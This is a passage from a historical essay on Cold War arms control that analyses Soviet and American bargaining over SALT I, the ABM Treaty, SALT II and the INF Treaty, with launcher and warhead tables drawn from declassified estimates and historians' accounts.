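| 1970 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 | 1,361 | 317 | 1,678 | 98 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 | 1,511 | 407 | 1,918 | 112 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 | 1,547 | 503 | 2,050 | 120 |

### Whether parity opened the door

The bargaining model predicts that a follower that is catching up will delay, as the Soviet Union did. A freeze at the end of 1966 would have left the United States with 79 percent of the two countries' missile launchers, while the 1972 ceilings gave it 42 percent. If Soviet leaders expected to keep building at close to the 1967 rate, they had good reason to wait, and waiting got them a larger share of the launchers.

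Garthoff gives a similar account, writing that the Soviet Union equivocated until it had numerical parity "in sight". When Kosygin accepted talks in June 1968, the Soviet total was still somewhere between 46 and 61 percent of the American one. By the end of 1969, a few weeks after the talks opened in Helsinki, the two ICBM forces stood at 1,053 and 1,054, but Soviet submarines still carried only a third as many missiles as American ones. The totals did not draw level until about the beginning of 1971, more than two years after Kosygin's acceptance, so Moscow did not wait for equality before agreeing to talk.

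In 1968 the trend favoured Moscow. CIA's *Strategic Offense*, a projection from about 1969, put Soviet operational launchers at 1,056 that year and about 2,500 in 1974. It assumed that the Soviet Union would keep adding 36 launchers a year for its largest missile, the SS-9, and 150 a year for the smaller SS-11, and would also deploy a newer type. The expected balance looked better for Moscow than the actual one, and the Americans, whose total had stopped growing in 1967, were the ones pressing for limits.

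Entering talks also did not require the Soviet Union to stop building. It added about 640 launchers between the end of 1969 and the end of 1971, while its diplomats negotiated. According to The Press' *Submarine Forces* (1970), defence officials in Washington thought in July 1970 that the Soviet fleet of missile submarines could match the 41 American boats by mid-1973, a year sooner than the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, had expected three months earlier. A government whose share of the weapons is growing can start negotiating early and settle late, so the date it enters talks is weaker evidence of the terms it will accept than the date it signs.

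By the time of signature, the Soviet Union had considerably more launchers than the United States. That lead cannot settle whether Moscow had wanted superiority all along, because Soviet officials thought that other weapons belonged in the comparison and that those weapons favoured the United States. American intelligence analysts argued about Soviet aims. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, an agency history, reports that most analysts in the 1960s were inclined to think the Soviets sought supremacy in every kind of strategic force. The Board of National Estimates, which was responsible for the government's formal forecasts, doubted that Moscow could realistically hope for a decisive lead.

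### Other reasons to negotiate

Kosygin also had a more immediate reason to accept: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. Johnson had suggested announcing the talks during a United Nations debate on the treaty, and the two leaders eventually chose 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature. Moscow wanted the treaty, not least to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the states that were giving up the bomb wanted the superpowers to limit their own arsenals. The treaty helps explain why Kosygin accepted when he did, but it explains less well why he had been so evasive the year before, when it was already under negotiation.

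Saving money was another possible motive. CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, an estimate of forces in October 1972, describes a "vigorous and costly buildup" over the previous decade, and the Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one. But a government desperate to save money probably wouldn't have added some 300 launchers a year from 1967 to 1971. The slowdown came late, and only in silos. The ICBM force grew by 308 launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. Perhaps the programme was nearing its planned size, or perhaps Moscow held back because it expected a freeze. Either way, Moscow gave up much less by accepting a limit on new silos in 1972 than it would have in 1968.

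The quarrel with China gave Soviet leaders a reason to want calmer relations with Washington. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969, eight months before the Helsinki meeting. Kosygin had accepted talks before then, so the fighting cannot have caused the original decision, but it may have made Soviet leaders keener to go through with it. China also led Soviet negotiators to ask for a larger arsenal. The historian Oyos notes, in an essay on Jimmy Carter's arms policy, that they repeatedly justified this by pointing to British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons as well as American ones.

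Oyos also stresses prestige. The Soviet Union could not match American economic power and relied on military strength for its influence abroad, so a limit on arms had to bring some political reward, such as negotiating with the United States as an equal. Three days after signing the missile agreements, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of principles that committed both countries to respect each other's security interests on the basis of equality. This motive is hard to separate from parity, because negotiating with only a quarter as many launchers as the United States would have advertised Soviet inferiority. Once it had three quarters as many and more on the way, the Soviet Union could expect other governments to see the talks as proof that it had become an equal.

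The invasion of Czechoslovakia showed that Moscow put control of Eastern Europe ahead of arms talks. Once the talks had begun, however, they gave Moscow a chance to bargain over American forces near Soviet borders. Soviet delegates wanted to count American aircraft that could reach Soviet territory from Europe or from carriers, and they wanted the United States to close its missile submarine bases abroad.

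Kosygin's letters and the delegates' statements do not show how Soviet leaders ranked all these aims. The growth in launchers best explains the change between 1967 and 1968. The other motives seem to have affected when Moscow acted and what it asked for.

### A freeze at unequal numbers

The summit produced a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which was to last five years while the two sides worked on a more complete agreement. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but they could finish those already under construction.

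The rule for submarines was looser. Each country could exceed its baseline number of launch tubes, up to a fixed maximum, if it dismantled one old launcher for each tube it added. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces an official American commentary that gives the figures behind the freeze.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
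| SLBM launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| SLBM launchers, maximum after trading in old ones | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The United States accepted 73 percent of the Soviet total of missile launchers, close to the 70 percent of American naval strength that Japan's admirals had wanted in 1921. The trade-in rule suited Moscow because the Soviet Union could exchange launchers for ageing ICBMs for tubes on new submarines. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972), a count dated four days before the signing, lists 209 of these older launchers.

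The submarine "freeze" also allowed the Soviet Union 740 tubes, slightly more than American intelligence thought it had. The CIA's best estimate was 612 tubes on modern submarines, built or under construction, and another 100 on older and experimental boats, for a total of 712.

American officials accepted the lower totals mainly because they had no plans to add missiles during the five years. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points for defending the agreements, concedes that the United States had "no ongoing program but MIRV". A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) system puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at a different target. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its new submarine missile was not due until the 1980s. By the CIA's count, the Soviet Union had 91 silos and about 200 submarine tubes under construction.

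The launcher figures support the officials' claim that they had no better alternative, though officials defending a deal naturally stress this. The American total had not changed since 1967. A freeze over the next five years would not stop the United States from building any launchers it had planned, and it would cap a Soviet force that the CIA had expected to reach 2,500. It is less clear how many launchers Moscow gave up, since Soviet silo construction had already slowed.

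The agreement also addressed the SS-9, the largest missile in the Soviet force. The CIA estimated its warhead at up to 25 megatons, and American planners feared it could destroy their missiles in their silos. The agreement prohibited converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, and the two sides understood that silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. But the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy", so Gerard Smith, the chief American delegate, could only put his own on record, and it did not bind the Soviet Union. The agreement also left out missiles on mobile launchers because the Soviets refused the ban the Americans wanted. Smith declared that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

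### How each side could count itself level

At the end of 1972, the United States had a combined total of 2,167 heavy bombers and missile launchers in service, and the Soviet Union had 2,207, a difference of less than 2 percent. The launcher totals alone suggest that the United States had agreed to be inferior, but they leave out heavy bombers, of which the United States had about 457 and the Soviet Union 157.

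The United States was far ahead in warheads. It had been fitting MIRVs to its ICBMs since 1970 and to its submarine missiles since 1971, and in 1972 its strategic forces carried roughly 7,900 warheads and bombs, compared with 2,600 for the Soviet Union. Its missiles were also more accurate. The agreement limited none of these advantages. In 1973 NATO told its members that the ceilings were "relatively large, but unequal", that they put no significant limit on the quality of the missiles apart from silo size, and that bombers and cruise missiles were not limited at all.

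Soviet negotiators counted British and French missile submarines together with American ones. In a formal statement on 17 May 1972, reproduced with the agreement's text in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), their chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, said the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 boats and 800 missile tubes for the United States and its NATO allies combined. If the allies built more, the Soviet Union would claim the right to match them. He said that even the higher Soviet ceiling "only partially compensates" for the Soviet disadvantage in submarine deployment, because American boats could operate from bases abroad. Smith replied a week later that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing.

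American officials could see the extra Soviet launchers as fairly offset by American bombers and MIRVs, while Soviet officials could see them as partly making up for America's foreign bases and hostile allies. Neither government had to accept the other's way of counting. This probably made the Interim Agreement possible, but it left the dispute over what to count to the next round of talks.

The American advantage in warheads was also less durable than it looked. Between the end of 1972 and the end of 1977, the United States added almost 3,000 missile warheads without adding launchers. But the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in 1975, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. By the end of 1977 it had more ICBM warheads than the United States, and by 1980 more than twice as many (5,002 to 2,144). Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, points out that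 SALT did not limit this expansion. The United States kept its lead in total warheads into the 1980s because of its submarines and bombers.

Garthoff blames the failure to ban MIRVs on the year's delay in talks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Talks in the autumn of 1968 would have started before the United States had a tested and deployable MIRV system. By the time the delegations met, it had one, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

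According to the American briefing notes, Washington tried to limit both the testing and the deployment of MIRVs, and the Soviet counterproposals amounted to a rejection. Moscow proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. A test ban would have left the United States with a working MIRV system and the Soviet Union without one. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and satellites could not have verified the production ban. Moscow accepted a freeze on launchers, where it had drawn ahead, but not on MIRVs, where it was behind and expected to improve.

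### What Washington wanted

Historians disagree about whether the American government meant to keep these advantages. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes, and then challenges, the older view that American negotiators drew on Schelling and Halperin and sought stability, so that neither side would gain by striking first. Limits on missile defences and on missiles that could destroy an opponent's silos both served this aim. Smith used this language in May 1972 when he said the next round should reduce threats to the survivability of each side's retaliatory forces. The following month, Henry Kissinger told Congress that restricting defences would also reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

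More recent work describes SALT as a competitive American strategy. John D. Maurer, who distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of arms control, makes this argument in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), and Brendan Rittenhouse Green makes a related case in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). In Cameron's summary of this school, Washington used SALT to cap Soviet numbers without restricting American strengths in high technology, including the accurate weapons that stability theorists considered most dangerous. In his own research on the strategic arms reduction talks of the 1980s, Cameron finds that American officials used the vocabulary of stability to tip the balance in their favour. This makes it more plausible that their predecessors did the same, but it is not direct evidence about 1972.

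The terms of the Interim Agreement fit the competitive account well. The agreement stopped new silos, which only the Soviet Union was building, and did not limit MIRVs, bombers or accuracy. Kissinger's hope for an American edge, expressed in a memorandum of May 1969, also supports this account. The MIRV proposal is harder to reconcile with it. If Washington sincerely wanted a ban, it was ready to give up its most important advantage for the sake of stability. But the American version required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had long refused, so some in the American government may have offered it expecting Moscow to reject it.

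It is also hard to tell the two motives apart where they recommend the same thing. Restricting the SS-9 promoted stability by protecting American silos, but it also favored the United States by holding back the weapon in which the Soviet Union was strongest. The briefing notes suggest a plainer explanation for the unequal launcher totals. The United States had no missiles or submarines ready to build, so its negotiators had little to trade and accepted a freeze that required them to give up nothing. They may have noticed afterwards how well it matched American strengths. The historians who emphasize competition are more persuasive about what Nixon and Kissinger hoped for than about how much of the result the two men designed.

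### Equal ceilings

Many senators did not find the hidden advantages reassuring. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected to a deal that gave the Soviet Union about 650 more launchers, and he attached an amendment to the resolution by which Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972. The amendment urged the president to seek a permanent treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet limits. The word "intercontinental" left out the British, French and Europe-based American weapons that Moscow wanted to include. According to Oyos, American leaders came to regard any deliberate inequality in the Soviet Union's favour as militarily and politically unacceptable. They settled on "essential equivalence", under which the two forces could differ in their parts if their overall strength was equal.

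In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Bombers now counted toward the limit, as the Americans wished, but allied forces and American aircraft in Europe did not.

Ford and Brezhnev set equal limits high enough that neither country had to make a serious cut. At the end of 1974 the United States had 2,106 launchers and bombers, so it could add almost 300 under the limit of 2,400. The Soviet Union had 2,423 and would have to give up about two dozen. The United States had around 800 launchers with MIRVs and the Soviet Union had none in service, so both could add more under the limit of 1,320.

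When President Carter proposed much deeper reductions in March 1977, the Soviet leadership rejected them at once, and the negotiators returned to the Vladivostok framework. Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. Its ceiling began at 2,400 and was to fall to 2,250. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines a land-based missile as intercontinental only if its range exceeds 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the two countries' mainlands. An American missile in West Germany could therefore reach Soviet territory without counting towards the limit. The Senate never ratified the treaty, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended its remaining support, but both governments kept to its main limits until 1986.

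## Why the United States wanted the 1972 treaty on missile defences

On the day they signed the freeze on launchers, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which all but banned defences against long-range missiles. The treaty is a counterexample to the idea that the country ahead in a technology has no reason to accept limits. The United States could develop better radars, computers and interceptors than the Soviet Union, yet it had been asking for limits since the mid-1960s. American officials still feared falling behind because they doubted that Congress would pay for what the country's engineers could build.

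### How a defence can threaten a rival

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one also has 200 interceptors that can each stop one missile. If its rival launches everything, 800 missiles get through. But if the country with the interceptors attacks first and destroys 850 of its rival's missiles on the ground, it can stop the remaining 150. A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack could therefore make it safer to start a war. Strategists call the weakened reply "ragged" retaliation. Cameron explains that Schelling and Halperin's approach to arms control favoured banning defences that could absorb it.

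If one power built missile defences, its rival would probably respond by building more missiles, as Kissinger warned Congress in 1972. The National Security Archive adds that those missiles would create pressure for more defensive sites.

Defending missile silos is less threatening than defending cities, because it protects a country's ability to retaliate but leaves its population exposed. But a rival cannot be sure that a small system will not be expanded into a large one. In 1971, Nixon hoped to exploit this uncertainty. He thought Soviet negotiators might make concessions if they feared that an American defence of silos would grow to cover the whole country.

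Some officials in Washington did not want the Soviet Union to be able to retaliate. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a complete ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would strengthen Soviet retaliation after an American first strike. He thought the size of that retaliation might affect a president's resolve in a crisis.

### Why both sides could feel behind

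The Soviet Union started building missile defences first. American analysts judged in the CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* (1965) that it had given them high priority for nearly ten years and had begun to deploy a system around Moscow. They thought this system would probably start operating in 1968 but did not know how it would work.

The United States had deployed no missile defences, but it led in design. In *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), American officials told their NATO allies that the Soviet interceptor, the Galosh, was roughly similar to the American Spartan but less advanced. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American strengths in precision manufacturing, electronics and digital computing would eventually let the United States build a far better system than the Soviet Union could.

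Each government had reason to think it was behind. The Soviet Union was installing Galosh interceptors near Moscow while the American sites were still empty, and American officials could imagine the Soviet network spreading to other cities. Soviet officials could compare the Galosh with what American industry might produce in ten years.

Neither system was very effective. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*, nuclear explosions, including those from the system's own interceptors, could blind the Moscow radars, and missiles from some directions might escape detection. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Very modest expectations* (2012) reproduces a 1985 Soviet memorandum on the improved version that entered service in 1979. According to the memorandum, this version could stop a single ballistic missile, and only from some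 directions.

American officials privately had a similarly low opinion of their own programme. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides reported that four defence sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, from the heaviest attack they projected for 1979. Each side had reason to fear mostly how the other's system might develop.

### How the two governments changed places

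As early as January 1964, the head of the American arms control agency suggested over lunch that both countries give up any major defence, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes this account from the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin. Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation to the strategic arms talks, sums up Moscow's view at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

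In London in February 1967, Premier Kosygin told Harold Wilson's government that it was misanthropic to choose offensive weapons because they were cheaper, according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), which is based on the British record. But in the same conversation he accepted that one side's defences led the other to build more missiles. He called defences very costly and said he did not want to develop them. His main objection was that any money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons. He also thought the United States was doing less work on defences than the Soviet Union.

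Kosygin took much the same position in June, when he met Johnson at Glassboro. Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and he wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back without a Soviet promise to do the same. Read's official summary, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, records that Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, urged limits over lunch. Kosygin said he would agree only if the two countries considered offensive and defensive weapons together, and McNamara and Johnson replied that they had meant both all along.

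Two days later Johnson told Kosygin that he had delayed full development of an American system to leave room for talks, and asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that Vietnam and the Middle East should come first. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, had said more bluntly at the first lunch, according to Time, that the Soviet Union needed a defence against American missiles.

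In December 1970 the Soviet Union wanted to limit defences first and leave offensive missiles for later. The United States refused to separate the two. Packard (1970), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Packard) to President Nixon*, argued that a separate agreement would give up an American programme in return for nothing and would not limit the missiles that programme was designed to stop.

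The change followed a shift in the balance of missiles. At the time of Glassboro, the Soviet Union had fewer than half as many launchers as the United States. A limit on defences alone would have removed its only lead and left it facing a much larger force. Ambassador Timerbaev, another Soviet diplomat whose account Nazarkin includes, gives this as the reason Moscow preferred early on to limit offensive weapons. By the end of 1970, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, and a limit on defences alone would have stopped the American defence programme while the Soviet Union kept building silos.

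The Soviet Union also seems to have lost confidence in its own system. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that it had significantly scaled back its plans for defending Moscow. They thought Soviet leaders had probably recognised that a determined attacker could overwhelm the interceptors or use them up. Meanwhile the American programme had grown from research into a plan for 12 sites. All of these developments made a race in defences look worse for the Soviet Union in 1970 than in 1967, but Soviet records are too thin to show which mattered most to the leadership.

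### The fear of Congress

American expectations had also worsened, for domestic reasons. In 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin defence of American cities against Chinese missiles. Woolf (2020), in the *Arms Control Today* article *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, describes Sentinel as an attempt to hold down costs while recognising the political value of missile defence. In March 1969 the Nixon administration replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. Its first two sites would protect Minuteman silos in North Dakota and Montana, and later ones would defend the population against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

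Many senators wanted to stop the planned missile defence system. On the eve of the vote, the New Zealand Press Association reported their arguments that the system would not work, that it would cost several times the Pentagon's estimate, and that deploying it would endanger an agreement with Moscow. Supporters pointed to the multiple-warhead missiles they expected the Soviet Union to deploy.

On 6 August 1969 Senator Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, proposed an amendment to end all spending on Safeguard but allow research on other kinds of defence. The Senate split 50 to 50, which defeated the amendment because it needed a majority, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out. Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, and Woolf and others credit him with saving the programme, though his vote was unnecessary. A second amendment, which would have allowed research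 but no deployment, failed 49 to 51 the same day, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

The result changed minds in the Pentagon. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Laird and Packard had wanted all 12 sites but decided by the autumn that Congress would not pay for them any time soon. They began to support a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to whatever defences Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, also wanted to limit defences, but because they considered them dangerous whichever country had them.

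After that, the administration remained unsure of support in Congress for missile defences. In August 1970 an attempt to remove $322.2 million for additional sites failed by only 47 to 52, according to Voteview. The following January, Kissinger's aides thought Congress was highly unlikely to fund a defence of the whole country and might cancel Safeguard altogether. That month Laird wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that it might be appropriate to give up a nationwide defence in exchange for an acceptable agreement. He still wanted to protect the Minuteman force if later talks did not remove the threat to it.

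These worries also led to clumsy bargaining. In April 1970 the American delegation offered a limit of one site each, around Moscow and Washington. This suited the Soviet Union, which was already building at Moscow, but not the United States, which was building on the northern plains and whose Congress strongly opposed a site at Washington. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegates showed interest almost at once, and by the end of the month Laird was worried that news of their response would leak and damage Safeguard in the Senate. Kissinger admitted the next year that he could not understand how his government had come to accept the idea.

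The United States then tried to improve the terms. In March 1971 it proposed four American sites and one Soviet site, which the Soviet delegates found absurd. It then reduced its proposal to three American sites, and later to two. By that time Laird and Packard were interested in a different design, with thousands of short-range interceptors placed beside missile silos, and they wanted a treaty that would allow it while limiting Soviet defences to Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal terms.

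### Whether Safeguard was a successful bargaining chip

A bargaining chip is a weapon programme that a government funds or continues partly to trade it away. The administration defended Safeguard as a bargaining chip in 1970, and the argument helped it win that year's vote. The timing seems to support the argument. In 1967, when the United States had not yet decided to deploy any defences, Kosygin would not discuss them on their own. After the Senate funded Safeguard, Soviet negotiators asked for a limit on defences. A State Department paper from January 1970 warned that Moscow might lose almost all its incentive to negotiate if Congress rejected the next phase. Kenneth Rush, by then deputy defence secretary, called the system a "catalyst" for the agreement when he visited the North Dakota site in September 1972, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*.

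Woolf doubts that Safeguard caused the treaty. She points out that Soviet leaders probably knew how narrow the votes were and may have discounted the programme's value. They may also have wanted limits because of the cost and technical problems of their own defences. She also finds a tension in the argument, since the programme could not easily prove American commitment to missile defence if Washington was ready to give it away. *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 article in The Christian Science Monitor, noted that the only chip ever cashed was one that Congress and the public had strongly opposed.

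Safeguard probably did little to persuade the Soviet Union to limit defences. Soviet delegates accepted the one-site offer almost as soon as they heard it. Their government was already cutting back the defences around Moscow, and Kosygin had complained about the expense before the United States announced any deployment.

The treaty more plausibly helped the United States win a freeze on offensive missiles, which Moscow would have preferred to put off. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* uses Nixon's secret White House recordings from 1971 to show how firmly he and Kissinger insisted on linking the two. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger told Dobrynin privately that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM silos. Dobrynin confirmed in February that the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, agreed in principle, though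 it still preferred to limit defences alone. The two governments announced the bargain on 20 May. The United States was building no new launchers of its own that it could offer to stop, so its defence programme was the obvious thing to trade.

Even this was not due to Safeguard alone. Kissinger also delayed talks on the status of Berlin, which he thought Moscow was anxious to conclude, and he expected the American opening to China to make Soviet leaders more flexible. The freeze also required the Soviet Union to give up fairly little, because its silo construction was slowing. Some senators had argued in 1970 that money for research would give the negotiators enough leverage. They may have been right, because Laird's confidence rested on American electronics and computing, which would have continued to worry Moscow whether or not the United States built the Safeguard site in North Dakota.

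### What the treaty allowed

The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptor launchers each, one around its capital and one protecting ICBM silos. It banned any defence of a country's whole territory, and any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. It also restricted radars, to make it harder for either country to prepare a larger system. The Senate approved the treaty in August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. A protocol signed in 1974 lowered the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States kept its North Dakota site, which it soon closed because the benefits did not justify the cost.

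The treaty set equal limits, but the Soviet Union kept a defence and the United States soon had none. In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office expected critics to complain of "a worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense", while Moscow's system offered some protection against British, French and Chinese missiles. It suggested replying that Congress would not fund the full Safeguard system under any circumstances, but that without a treaty the Soviet Union could have built a comprehensive defence, and fewer American missiles would then have got through.

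The notes say that the Soviet Union was in full production of ABMs, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's finding, two years earlier, that it had scaled back its plans. If Moscow did not intend to defend the rest of the country, the United States gained less from the treaty than its officials thought. The United States also gave up less than the size of Safeguard suggests, because Congress would probably not have paid for most of it. Pessimism on both sides probably made a deal easier. The Americans feared being left without a defence while the Soviet system grew, and the Soviets had reason to fear that American technology would eventually win. Each side could therefore prefer equal limits to the race it expected.

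American supporters of missile defence also won two concessions that mattered later. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of defence and some testing, even though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. It also let either country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its "supreme interests", a clause Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. Laird and others who wanted an American advantage saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until the technology and the mood in Congress improved.

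### The American withdrawal

By the 1980s the Soviet Union was the treaty's chief defender. President Reagan wanted to develop defences in space under the Strategic Defense Initiative, and his lawyers argued that the treaty allowed much more testing than earlier administrations had believed. Soviet leaders feared that such a system could stop whatever missiles they had left after an American first strike. They asked the United States to promise not to withdraw from the treaty for 15 to 20 years, and later for ten. They dropped that demand in 1989 but reserved the right to leave START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, if the United States broke the ABM Treaty.

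The fears that had made the treaty attractive to Laird had faded by the late 1990s. The Soviet Union no longer existed, a nationwide Russian defence was not a serious prospect, and Congress was no longer the obstacle it had been. Supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready for serious testing, and they wanted protection from countries such as North Korea and Iraq. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to permit a limited defence, but Russia refused. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

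*The Purposes of Arms Control* calls the US withdrawal, in some ways, the "natural culmination" of the treaty's founding principles. This fits what Laird and Packard wanted, but Gerard Smith had hoped for a permanent ban. The treaty also lasted for a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though the fear of falling behind had ended. By then it had gained other supporters, including people who thought deep cuts in offensive missiles would be impossible without it. The new concern about small missile arsenals gave the United States a positive reason to leave, and the treaty might have lasted longer without that concern.

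Still, leaving the treaty was much less risky once the United States was no longer afraid. In 1972, withdrawal would have freed the Soviet Union to build a defence that American officials dreaded. Thirty years later, Russia was the side that feared a race, and it had little to threaten in return. It did not even use the right it had reserved in 1991 to leave START.

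## The 1987 missile treaty and the claim that a build-up brings a rival to talks

The SALT agreements did not cover land-based missiles with ranges under 5,500 kilometres. In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy a new missile of this kind, the SS-20, which could hit Western Europe from deep inside Soviet territory. NATO had no comparable missile, and the United States responded by sending missiles to Europe. In 1987 President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the Soviet Union to destroy all its SS-20s and the United States to destroy the missiles it had sent. People who think a build-up brings a rival to talks often cite the treaty as their best example.

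### The SS-20 and NATO's reply

The table's figures up to 1981 come from a declassified count in the CIA's *The SS-20* (2007). The next two come from British ministers' answers in Parliament (Hansard, 1983; Hansard, 1984). The last is an American count from the *Los Angeles Times* article *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts*. The table leaves out spare missiles. Each missile carried three warheads.

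| Date | SS-20s deployed | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1977 | 9 | 27 |
| End of 1978 | 72 | 216 |
| End of 1979 | 144 | 432 |
| End of 1980 | 198 | 594 |
| Mid-1981 | 252 | 756 |
| March 1982 | 300 | 900 |
| March 1984 | 378 | 1,134 |
| October 1985 | 441 | 1,323 |

About 70 percent of the SS-20s could reach Western Europe, according to Hansard (1982). The Soviet Union and its allies had stronger conventional forces there, so NATO threatened to meet an invasion with short-range nuclear weapons. Moscow could now answer a NATO nuclear strike by firing SS-20s at Western Europe. The United States could then strike back at Soviet territory only with its long-range forces, which would risk a Soviet attack on American cities. European governments doubted that an American president would take that risk.

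On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers adopted the dual-track decision. The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with a single warhead, according to NATO. The Pershings would go to West Germany, and the cruise missiles would be divided among West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Deployment would begin in late 1983, and in the meantime Washington would try to negotiate limits. Woolf points out that the missiles were more than bargaining chips, because Europeans had reasons besides the SS-20 to doubt American protection, and NATO said it needed new missiles even if Moscow agreed to limits.

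### From zero to zero

Leonid Brezhnev had offered to stop at 120 SS-20s if NATO rejected the American missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. After NATO's decision, the Carter administration asked for equal limits. Moscow proposed a freeze on medium-range forces in Europe, which would have preserved its SS-20s and kept the American missiles out.

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. The limits would be equal, but the Soviet Union would have to trade hundreds of existing missiles for American ones that had not yet arrived. It refused and proposed gradual reductions that would also have counted American aircraft in Europe.

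The two governments had also switched positions on a general nuclear freeze. Cooper (2025) recalls in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* that Johnson wanted one in 1967, when the Soviet Union was behind and catching up. By the early 1980s Moscow supported a freeze, and Reagan opposed it because it would lock in a Soviet advantage he was trying to reduce.

The American deployment began in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Moscow also ended a moratorium on new SS-20s that Brezhnev had announced in March 1982, and it started work on another base in the west of the country. The number of SS-20s rose by 63 between March 1984 and October 1985.

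In November 1984 the two governments agreed to resume talks, and in January 1985 Andrei Gromyko and George Shultz, the American secretary of state, agreed that negotiators would discuss intermediate-range missiles, long-range forces and space weapons in parallel. The talks opened in March, the month Gorbachev took power.

Moscow made most of the later concessions. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French missiles, but he tied any deal to limits on American missile-defence research. He abandoned that condition in February 1987. In April he agreed to include shorter-range missiles, and in July he accepted a worldwide ban. He and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and lasted until August 2019.

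| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union, which was ahead, gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the gap in deployed warheads was even larger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, the United States had 108 Pershing IIs and 256 cruise missiles in place when the leaders signed, or 364 warheads against 1,323 on the Soviet SS-20s.

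### What the deployment changed

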